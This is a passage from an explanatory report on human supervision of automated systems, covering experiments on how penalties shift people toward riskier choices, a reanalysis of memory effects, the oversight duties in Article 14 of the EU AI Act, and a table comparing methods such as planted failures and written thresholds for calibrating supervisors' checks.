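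With a tax of 0.4, the moderately risky button usually paid 1.6 points, slightly more than the very risky one. With a tax of 0.8 it usually paid only 1.2, so the very risky button gave the better result in almost every round. In the first experiment, which had 85 participants, the expected accident rate was 1.9 per cent with no tax, 1.4 per cent with the lower tax and 1.8 per cent with the higher one. A second experiment with 161 people compared the two taxes when the safe button paid different amounts. These are the results for the last 75 of 100 rounds:

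| Safe button pays | Tax | Chose moderate risk | Chose high risk | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.4 | 54% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 1.35 | 0.8 | 11% | 33% | 2.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 62% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 21% | 49% | 3.6% |

The higher tax drove people away from the button it targeted, but many moved to the more dangerous one. The standardised effect on accidents was 0.66 when the safe button paid little and 0.26 when it paid more. A supervisor might react similarly to a penalty for hasty checks. If signing off a run without looking carries no penalty, it becomes the easiest option on nearly every run. The employer would have to penalise false sign-offs at least as reliably as hasty checks, or make proper checks easier.

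Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed the data and found that the averages hid two kinds of people. They assumed that people update the value *Q* of an option after each result *R* by the rule

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × *R*.

About 32 per cent of people had an α of at least 0.85, so only the last result or two affected their choices. Another 64 per cent had an α of 0.15 or less and considered a much longer record. The first group averaged 3.08 accidents under the two taxes, and the second averaged 1.82. Both groups became more cautious right after an accident, but the first group's caution was gone by the next round.

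A supervisor of System B who sees a failure after only sound runs would stop checking after three more sound runs if their α is 0.9, but after 36 if it is 0.1. Spektor and Wulff argue that measures aimed at people with short memories could work nearly as well as a tax on everyone. An employer could, for example, remind those supervisors of the last failure for several weeks afterward.

### What European law asks of oversight

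Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency to override a system too often.

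These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Vicente and Matute cite legal scholars who complain that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. A general warning, which a provider might use to try to satisfy the rule on over-reliance, had little effect on assisted decisions in their third experiment. Planted failures would give better evidence that overseers can catch errors. An inverse-weighted display would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers interpret the output correctly, since it would show them a false failure rate.

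### Choosing a method for each supervisor

The table shows each method's likely effect on the two supervisors. Some entries are based on experiments with gambles or on the calculations above, not on tests with people who supervise machines.

| Method | Overweights failure and checks System A | Underweights failure and skips checks on System B |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-weighted display | May help if the assumed curve is right | Makes the error worse |
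| True rate with both costs | May help | May help, until experience outweighs it |
| Counts of past outcomes | May reduce needless checks | May make the error worse |
| Simulated runs | May reduce needless checks | Helps only if the runs include enough failures |
| Planted failures | Likely to add needless checks | Should help, and may improve detection |
| Written threshold | Helps if the costs are right | Helps if the costs are right |
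| Warnings, and pauses when trust is high | Little use, and may add needless checks | May help |
| Supporting explanations when trust is low | May help | Little use |
| Small, regular penalties for skipping | Adds needless checks | Helps if no worse option escapes the penalty |

A supervisor can move from the first column to the second after a month of runs without failures. An employer who installs a reassuring display for new supervisors should therefore be ready to remove it, and may later need to plant failures instead. A written threshold doesn't need to change as the supervisor gains experience, but the employer should revise it whenever the failure rate or the loss from a failure changes.
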